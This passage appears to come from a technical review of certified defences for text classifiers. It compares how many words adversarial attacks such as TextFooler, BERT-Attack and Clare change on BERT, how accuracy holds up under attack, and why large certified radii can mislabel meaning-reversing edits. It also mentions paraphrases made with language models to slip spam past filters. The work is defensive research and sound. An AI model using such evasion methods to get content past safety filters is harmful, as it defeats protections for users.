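- BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), can also insert new words beside the important ones.
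- Clare can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words into one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, have it find the most damaging edit at every position before it makes any of them.

### From a share of the text to a number of words

The papers give the average share of words changed. The table multiplies this share by the average length of the texts to estimate how many words three attacks on BERT change. The last column gives the median certified radii for RanMASK and CERT-ED when they hide or delete 90% of the words.

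| Texts | Attack | Attacks that succeeded | Share of words changed | Average length | Words changed | Certified medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | TextFooler | 87% | 22.0% | 43 | 9.5 | 4 and 3 |
| AG-News | BERT-Attack | 89% | 15.4% | 43 | 6.6 | 4 and 3 |
| AG-News | Clare | 79% | 6.1% | 46 | 2.8 | 4 and 3 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 85% | 6.1% | 215 | 13.1 | 2 and 2 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 87% | 4.4% | 215 | 9.5 | 2 and 2 |

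The word counts are approximate. If an attack changes a smaller share of the words in long texts than in short ones, as seems likely, multiplying the average share by the average text length overstates the count.

An average Clare attack on AG-News is within CERT-ED's median radius of 3. The two numbers are comparable because Li and colleagues count Clare's insertions and merges the same way edit distance does. RanMASK's radius of 4 covers a Clare attack only if every edit is a replacement. On both datasets, the average TextFooler and BERT-Attack attacks change more words than either median radius, and more than the ceiling of 6 words at this noise level.

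These counts depend heavily on the attack. On a set of real and fake news articles averaging 885 words, TextFooler changed 11.7% of the words (about 104) and BERT-Attack changed 1.1% (about 10). Both attacks targeted the same kind of classifier and had similar success. The number of words an attack changes is therefore only an upper limit on the number that must change to fool the classifier.

The share of words an attack changes also depends on its settings. When Li and colleagues reran BERT-Attack on AG-News to compare it with Clare, it changed 7.9% of the words and succeeded on 63% of texts. The original BERT-Attack paper reported about twice that share of words and an 89% success rate. The two differences may be connected, because the rerun's average includes only successful attacks, so failing on difficult texts lowers it.

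The counts were also measured on undefended classifiers. After Li and colleagues added Clare's altered texts to BERT's training data, the average number of words Clare changed rose from about three to five, and its success rate fell to 61%.

Jin and colleagues also measured how much it matters which words are replaced. When they replaced the same share of words in AG-News texts, 22%, at random positions, BERT's accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 12.5% when TextFooler picked the positions. RanMASK's β = *p* supports only a guarantee that holds on average over random positions, and such a guarantee would be little help against these attacks.

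### Accuracy under attack

Huang and colleagues ran all five attacks on 1,000 texts from each dataset. The smoothed classifiers voted over 100 copies of the text per query, and the attacks had access to the vote shares. Each attack had ten minutes per text, and Clare also had a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the percentage of texts that the classifier still labelled correctly, with 90% of the words hidden or deleted in the smoothed classifiers' copies. The BAE column is for the version that only inserts words.

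| Texts and classifier | No attack | Clare | BAE | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, undefended | 94.5 | 29.5 | 58.5 | 29.0 | 22.1 | 43.5 |
| AG-News, RanMASK | 91.7 | 77.3 | 79.6 | 45.1 | 48.5 | 47.7 |
| AG-News, CERT-ED | 92.0 | 67.9 | 78.1 | 54.4 | 56.1 | 56.9 |
| IMDB, undefended | 94.8 | 50.3 | 28.1 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 30.0 |
| IMDB, RanMASK | 86.9 | 85.5 | 81.9 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 45.9 |
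| IMDB, CERT-ED | 87.9 | 82.3 | 71.1 | 55.3 | 54.0 | 49.9 |

CERT-ED's median certified radius on IMDB is only 2 words, yet 54.0% of the reviews withstood TextFooler, which changes about 13 words in an average attack on BERT. With the undefended classifier, 8.0% of the reviews withstood it.

The certificate covers any two edits, while TextFooler only swaps synonyms and can make far more than two swaps, so the 54.0% is not an upper limit that can be compared with the certificate's lower limit. To measure how much the certificate underestimates robustness, a tester would have to limit the attack to two edits and let it use any words.

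Huang and colleagues note that few people have a reason to disguise the topic of a news item, so they also tested more plausible targets. On the Spam-assassin emails, where CERT-ED's median radius is 6, its accuracy stayed between 94.3% and 95.5% under all five attacks. TextFooler reduced the undefended spam filter's accuracy to 36.2%.

### Why so many reviews survive

One reason is that the certificate counts every copy containing a changed word as a vote for the other label. At a 90% deletion rate, if an attacker replaces 13 words of a review, about 75% of the copies contain at least one replacement. If only a third of those copies switch to the other label, a review that started with 95% of the vote still has about 70%.

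Huang and colleagues' transfer tests support this explanation. They gave CERT-ED's smoothed classifier altered reviews with which TextFooler had fooled the undefended classifier. CERT-ED labelled 78.6% of them correctly, compared with 88.9% of the originals. Most of the alterations probably changed more than two words, but TextFooler had not chosen them to fool CERT-ED.

The attacks also search only a small part of the possible edits. TextFooler replaces one word at a time and doesn't go back to try other combinations. When it fails, some combination of the same synonyms may still change the model's prediction.

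The time limit may also raise the survival rates, because an attack that times out counts as a survival. TextFooler attacks on CERT-ED took an average of 173 seconds per IMDB review, and a timeout takes 600 seconds, so at most 29% of the attacks can have timed out. At least 25% of the reviews therefore survived a search that ran to the end, which is still about three times the undefended classifier's 8.0%. Attacks on RanMASK took an average of 302 seconds, so timeouts could account for nearly all of the 53.0% survival rate.

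The limits distort the Clare results even more. On IMDB, Clare left the undefended classifier with 50.3% accuracy, far more than TextFooler did, although Clare was the more successful attack on AG-News in its own developers' tests. Most of Clare's attacks on RanMASK timed out on IMDB, so the 85.5% in the table mainly reflects the ten-minute limit. On AG-News, Clare made an average of 8,891 queries against CERT-ED but only 4,253 against the slower RanMASK, so RanMASK's higher accuracy there may be due to a weaker attack.

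### Votes that give an attack nothing to follow

TextFooler and similar attacks rely on small drops in the correct label's score to identify useful edits, but a vote can hide those drops. Suppose a base classifier gives "sports" a score of 0.97 on every copy of the news item, and replacing "striker" lowers the score to 0.80. All 100 copies still vote for sports, as they did before the edit, so the vote count doesn't show that "striker" was a good word to change.

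Zeng and colleagues measured the effect on AG-News by running TextFooler against two versions of each smoothed classifier, one that counted votes and one that averaged the base classifier's scores. An ordinary BERT kept 5.6% accuracy under the same attack.

| Classifier | What it can certify | Accuracy with averaged scores | Accuracy with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | any number of listed swaps | 26.1% | 78.6% |
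| RanMASK, 5% hidden | nothing | 13.2% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | up to 6 words | 47.3% | 51.9% |

When RanMASK combines predictions by voting, it looks more robust at 5% masking, where no certificate is possible, than at 90%, but the order reverses when it averages scores instead. Copies with only 5% of the words hidden are nearly identical, so they nearly always vote the same way and give TextFooler no signal to guide its edits. At 90% masking, the copies differ more and their votes are more mixed, which TextFooler can use to choose its edits.

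The effect isn't universal. On IMDB with 30% of the words hidden, RanMASK did worse with votes than with averaged scores under TextFooler (18.0% versus 23.5%) and BERT-Attack. It did better with votes only under DeepWordBug.

Zeng and colleagues recommend averaged scores for research on defences, but the certificates apply only to the vote. A stronger test would let the attack guide its search by the averaged scores while still requiring it to change the vote. An attacker with a copy of the base classifier could run this attack.

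CERT-ED's 54.0% may also be partly due to signals being hidden from the attacker. At a 90% deletion rate, a replaced word appears in only about ten of the 100 copies. A vote share of 90% typically varies by about three points from one sample to the next, so a replacement that lowers the true share by two points is hard to detect. An attacker could detect it more reliably by using more copies per query, but the search would be slower.

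### Two words inserted into a spam message

In the spam example mentioned earlier, CERT-ED's certificate for the altered message has a radius of 3, so it covers the original, which lacks the two words that Clare inserted. The votes allow a stronger conclusion. Suppose the deletion rate was 90%:

1. With two labels, a radius of 3 requires at least 77.1% of the vote on the altered message.
2. Both inserted words are missing from 81% of its copies, and these match the copies of the original.
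3. Even if all the other 19% voted for spam, spam would still hold 58.1 of the 81 points that match.
4. The original message therefore gets at least 58.1/81, or 71.7%, of its vote for spam.

A share of 71.7% is enough for a radius of 2 around the original, so CERT-ED would have caught the original message and every version of it with two inserted words. Subtracting the distance from the radius would have given a radius of only 3 − 2 = 1. This example is favorable to the certificate, since the attack needed only two edits and targeted a different classifier.

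### Do people still read the altered texts in the same way?

The developers of the attacks asked people to label original and altered texts, to check that the altered ones still deserved their original labels:

| Texts | Attack | People's accuracy on originals | People's accuracy on altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 91% | 85% |
| Three sentiment datasets | TextFooler | 90–96% | 79–83% |
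| Three sentiment datasets | BAE, replacing words | 90–96% | 84–85% |
| AG-News | TextFooler | 71% | 70% |
| AG-News | Clare | 71% | 68% |

The second row comes from Garg and Ramakrishnan, who compared TextFooler with their own attack. Jin and colleagues had reported a better result for TextFooler, with people giving 92% of altered film-review sentences the same label as the originals. That result was for an older network, which usually takes fewer changes to fool.

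In the table's worst case, people's accuracy fell by about 17 points. If one in six of TextFooler's successes on IMDB had changed the correct label, and we stopped counting those as errors, the undefended classifier's accuracy would rise from 8.0% to about 22%. The classifier would still be far less robust than the smoothed ones.

The AG-News rows are weak evidence that the attacks preserve labels. People agreed with the official label for only 71% of the unaltered items, and Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to overlapping topics such as business and technology. With so much disagreement before the attack, the test can miss real label changes.

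Keeping the label is also easier than keeping the meaning. In one example from Li and colleagues, a telephone company plans to deliver "live television" to its customers. TextFooler changes this to "viva television", which is nonsense, and Clare changes it to "cable television", which reads well but describes a different service. Both versions are still about technology, so a topic classifier should give them the original label.

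Automatic checks don't reliably catch such changes. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests, the version of BAE that both replaces and inserts words got higher similarity scores from the sentence encoder than the version that only replaces them, but people found its texts less natural and misjudged their sentiment more often.

Stricter standards make the attacks much less successful. When Li and colleagues added a language-model filter to TextFooler to remove replacements that don't fit the context, its success rate on AG-News fell from 56% to 23%. Successful attacks still typically changed about ten words, more than the certified medians. Relaxing a standard can reduce the number of words needed. Without the sentence-similarity check, TextFooler changed 4.0% of the words in an IMDB review instead of 6.1%, or about 9 words instead of 13.

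### A paraphrase that changes nearly every word

All five attacks try to leave most of the text alone. Someone who wants to get a message past a filter has no such need and can rewrite the whole thing. Take this invented sentence from a film review:

> I went in expecting very little, but the two leads are so funny together that I laughed all the way through.

A friend might report the same opinion like this:

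> My expectations were low, yet the main pair have such comic chemistry that I never stopped laughing.

The two sentences share only "the", "that" and "I". Turning the first, 21 words long, into the second takes 18 word edits. This exceeds CERT-ED's ceilings of 6 edits at a 90% deletion rate and 13 at 95%. At 99% the ceiling is 68, but about 81% of the copies of a text this short would be empty. Synonym lists don't help either, because the second sentence has a different number of words.

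Language models now produce rewrites like this on request, and an attacker can keep submitting them until the filter accepts one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may make many edits. A larger word radius would be a poor way to cover these rewrites, because a radius of 18 around a 21-word review would also include reviews with the opposite verdict.

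## How few words change what a text means

Far fewer than 18 edits can reverse a review's verdict. "The film is worth seeing" becomes a warning when someone adds "not", and "a brilliant ending" becomes a complaint when "dreadful" replaces "brilliant". For texts like these, a larger certified radius can make a classifier worse.

### Why a radius can be too large

The argument is short:

1. "The film is worth seeing" and "The film is not worth seeing" are one word edit apart, and their correct labels differ.
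2. Suppose a classifier has a certified radius of at least 1 at the first text, counting insertions.
3. The classifier then gives both texts the same label.
4. It therefore mislabels one of them.

This assumes that each text has a definite correct label, that the certificate covers the edit in question, and that the answers to both texts matter. RanMASK's certificate doesn't cover the added "not", because adding a word changes the text's length, but it does cover replacing "brilliant" with "dreadful". SAFER's certificate covers neither edit, unless a synonym list includes an antonym by mistake.

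Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) make the general argument in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Every input has some smallest change that alters its correct label. If the certified radius includes that change, the model must make an error, and if the radius is smaller, it excludes any larger changes that preserve the label. The paraphrase in the previous section kept the reviewer's opinion through 18 edits, while adding "not" reverses an opinion with one, so no single radius counted in words can include the paraphrase and exclude the negation.

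The limit is even tighter for two texts with different correct labels. If the classifier labels both correctly, their certified sets can't overlap, because it would have to give two labels to any text in both sets. So if the texts are *d* word edits apart, their radii can add up to at most *d* − 1. Two reviews five edits apart can have radii of 2 and 2, or 4 and 0, but not 3 and 2.

Testers compute certified accuracy only from the original test texts, so it doesn't reveal errors on edited versions of them. A classifier could have 100% certified accuracy at radius 1 and still mislabel every version in which changing one word reverses the text's meaning.

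Tramèr and colleagues found such errors in a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% against changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits within that limit to look like other digits. When a program made the changes, people relabelled 37% of the images, and the classifier agreed with people on 60%. When the researchers made the changes by hand, people relabelled 88%, and the classifier agreed with them on 12%. No one seems to have run the same test on a certified text classifier.

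### Reviews rewritten to mean the opposite

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise IMDB reviews so that the opposite label applied, without making unnecessary changes. The published excerpts include some very small edits. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another turned "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic".

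Two workers revised each review, and they mostly changed different words. Of all the positions that either worker changed, both changed only about a quarter on average, and 16% in the longest reviews. A review can evidently be reversed by editing it in different places.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers revise the same test reviews. They call the results contrast sets and describe them as nearly the opposite of adversarial examples, because the edits are meant to change the correct label. In one 35-word review, changing "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy" turned a complaint into praise. Another example took about eleven edits in roughly 100 words.

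| Who or what labelled the reviews | Who revised them | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (a simple classifier that weighs individual words) | crowd workers | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Bi-LSTM (an older neural network) | crowd workers | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| BERT, trained on 1,700 reviews | crowd workers | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT, trained on 19,000 reviews | crowd workers | 93.2% | 88.3% |
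| BERT | researchers | 93.8% | 84.2% |
| People | researchers | 94.3% | 93.9% |

People found the originals and revisions almost equally difficult, while BERT's accuracy was between 5 and 10 points lower on the revisions. BERT labelled both versions correctly for 77.8% of the researchers' pairs. A classifier whose certified radius at the original reached the revision would get none of those pairs right, because it would give both versions the same label. Ordinary training can instead make a model better at labelling revisions. When Kaushik and colleagues added 1,700 revised reviews to the 19,000 originals, BERT's accuracy on revisions rose to 93.9% and its accuracy on originals stayed at 93.2%.

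Changing one word can also reverse the meaning of texts other than film reviews. Gardner and colleagues also edited debate questions, where the task is to decide whether an argument supports a claim. Changing "worn" to "banned" in a claim about school uniforms reverses the answer. Across the ten datasets they edited, which cover tasks from reading comprehension to grammar, the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points.

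Neither team reports how many words its editors changed. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, examined 76 of the researchers' IMDB revisions and found an average edit distance of 14.9% of the review's words, which would be about 34 edits in the 230-word film review. The median certified radii on IMDB are 2 or 3 words at the usual noise levels, so most of these revisions probably change far more words than existing certificates cover.

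But the average is a poor guide to the smallest edit that would work. The editors had to keep the whole review coherent, so when they reversed the verdict they also had to change the sentences that supported it. Ross and colleagues also counted only revisions that changed their classifier's answer, which may exclude some of the subtlest ones. The evidence shows that reversals of one or two words exist, especially in short reviews, but not how common they are.

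A program can also find small edits, but they may not change the text's correct label. MiCE, built by Ross and colleagues, searches for small edits that change a classifier's answer. In one run over 5,000 IMDB reviews, 902 of its edits changed at most 5% of the words, or about 11 words in the film review. In one example, it changed only the rating, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier switched to negative even though the text still praised the film. Distances like these reflect what a classifier relies on, so they don't measure how far a text is from a change in its correct label.

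Small edits also miss many ways to express the opposite opinion. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated rewrites with larger changes, and in some settings these were better training data for sentiment classifiers than revisions made by hand.

### Sentiment compared with topic, spam and satire

The useful size of a radius depends on how the evidence for a task is spread through the text. In film reviews, much of the evidence is in a few phrases. Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on reviews after removing the passages that workers had changed to reverse the sentiment. The SVM's accuracy on complete original reviews fell from 80.0% to 57.8%, and BERT's fell from 87.4% to 49.2%, which is about chance level.

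Zeng and colleagues describe the extreme case, a text of neutral words with a single positive word, "love". They point out that if RanMASK hides fewer than half of the words, most copies still show "love" and the vote is correct. But a certificate for even one changed word requires hiding more than half of the words, which removes "love" from most copies.

The vote can still give the correct label when more words are hidden, but only by a narrow margin. If RanMASK hides 90% of the words, a text and a version with "hate" in place of "love" can get different labels only in the 10% of copies that show this word. If the smoothed classifier labels both texts correctly, their winning vote shares can average at most 55%, and neither text can have a certified radius above 0.

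The results on real datasets follow the same pattern. IMDB reviews and Spam-assassin emails have almost the same average length, so length can't explain the difference between them:

| Method and share of words removed | Accuracy on IMDB | Accuracy on Spam-assassin |
|---|---|---|
| RanMASK, 95% | 50.0% | 96.1% |
| CERT-ED, 95% | 85.6% | 97.8% |
| CERT-ED, 99% | 68.0% | 84.2% |

The 50.0% is probably due partly to RanMASK's trouble with long runs of blanks, so the last row is the fairer comparison. With just over two words left on average, the spam filter's accuracy was 16 percentage points higher than the sentiment classifier's. RanMASK also did no better than guessing on SST2 when 90% of the words were hidden, which leaves about two words of each sentence.

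Certified radii differ in the same way. Huang and colleagues report certified cardinalities separately for short and long texts, and these can be converted back into radii. With 90% of the words deleted, the median radius is 2 for the shortest quarter of the IMDB reviews, which average 92 words, and 5 for the shortest quarter of the emails, which average 74.

Satirical and unreliable news resembles spam in this respect. At 99% deletion, CERT-ED still labelled about 86% of the articles in both news datasets correctly. Huang and colleagues explain that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, while fake-news detection typically draws on features of the whole text. Evidence of a text's topic also seems to be spread across many words. MiCE had to change 26.1% of the words in newsgroup posts to change a classifier's topic label, compared with 17.3% for sentiment labels on IMDB reviews, though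 the newsgroup task also had six labels instead of two.

These figures describe the datasets, and even when the evidence for a label is spread across many words, a small edit may still matter. A filter may recognize spam from its general style, yet replacing one web address can turn a bank's genuine message into a fraudulent one.

### Three ways to exclude label-changing edits

Zeng and colleagues exclude such edits by definition. Their theorem for RanMASK covers an altered text *x′* only if it differs from the original *x* in at most *d* words and satisfies κ(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε, where κ measures how noticeable the change is and ε is the maximum allowed. They give no formula for κ and write that any change in meaning "should be judged manually". Their procedure for finding the radius uses the length of the text, the number of visible words and the votes, but not κ.

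The certificate is valid without κ. Adding κ to the theorem narrows the claim to edits that preserve the meaning, but it doesn't fix the classifier, which still gives the same label to "brilliant" and "dreadful".

A κ that always separated harmless edits from label-changing ones would be very hard to build. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if a distance always put inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, it would already solve the classification task. With one labelled example of each class, you could give any new text the label of its nearest example.

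Synonym lists are a rough version of κ that a certifier can compute. Besides the poor swaps that some lists contain, they have a problem that better lists wouldn't fix. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER's random synonym swaps on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They then attacked the models in two ways. One attack swapped in synonyms to change the model's answer. The other replaced a single word with its antonym and succeeded if the model's answer stayed the same:

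| Model and training | Synonym attack succeeded | Antonym attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 10.0% | 67.2% |

SAFER's certificate doesn't require the extra failures in the last column, because its word lists aren't supposed to include antonyms. Training a model to ignore some word changes seems to make it ignore others. The antonym figures are probably somewhat too high, since an antonym doesn't always change the correct answer, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. But this affects both kinds of training equally, so it doesn't explain the increase.

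Chen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with a training method that pulls a text's internal representation towards those of its synonym versions and pushes it away from those of its antonym versions. The method, which gives no certificate, reduced the antonym attack's success rate to between 33% and 39%, but the synonym attack's rose to between 26% and 28%, most of the way back to its rate under ordinary training.

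The remaining option is to choose the budget for each task, or even for each text. A radius of 6 words may be reasonable for a spam filter, but even a radius of 1 needs justification for short reviews. A tester could use contrast sets to measure the distance between each original and its revision, and count any certificate that reaches the revision as an error. This would catch some excessive radii but couldn't show that the others are safe, because an editor may have missed a smaller edit that reverses the meaning. Gardner and colleagues likewise note that contrast sets can expose a wrong decision boundary but can't confirm a right one.

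### When covering too many texts is safe

For some classifiers, it may not matter that the certified set includes texts with a different correct label. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, point out that spammers only try to make spam look legitimate. The same goes for people who spread malware or hate speech. The defender therefore needs certificates only for the harmful class. If the certified set around a spam message contains a few legitimate messages, the filter will block those, but this lets no spam through.

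This is a good reply to the argument above because it drops the argument's assumption that both answers matter equally. It also allows larger radii. Suppose CERT-ED's deletion rate is 90% and 98% of a message's copies vote for spam. If the filter blocks a message when more than half of its copies vote for spam, the certificate covers 6 edits. If it blocks when more than 20% do, the certificate covers 14 edits.

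But the filter now also blocks a legitimate message when 21% of its copies look like spam. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that as the threshold moves further, the classifier approaches one that labels every input harmful, which has an infinite certified radius and zero accuracy on harmless inputs. They therefore compare methods at the threshold where accuracy is equal for the two classes. Their experiments use images and malware, but the same check would work for text.

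So a radius that covers too much is safe when attackers want to change the label in only one direction and few legitimate texts lie close to harmful ones. Film and product reviews fail the first condition, since a seller may want to disguise both complaints about its own products and praise for a rival's. Hate-speech filters can fail the second. Someone who reports an abusive message by quoting it may add only four or five words, and a filter with a radius of 6 around the abusive message would block the report too.
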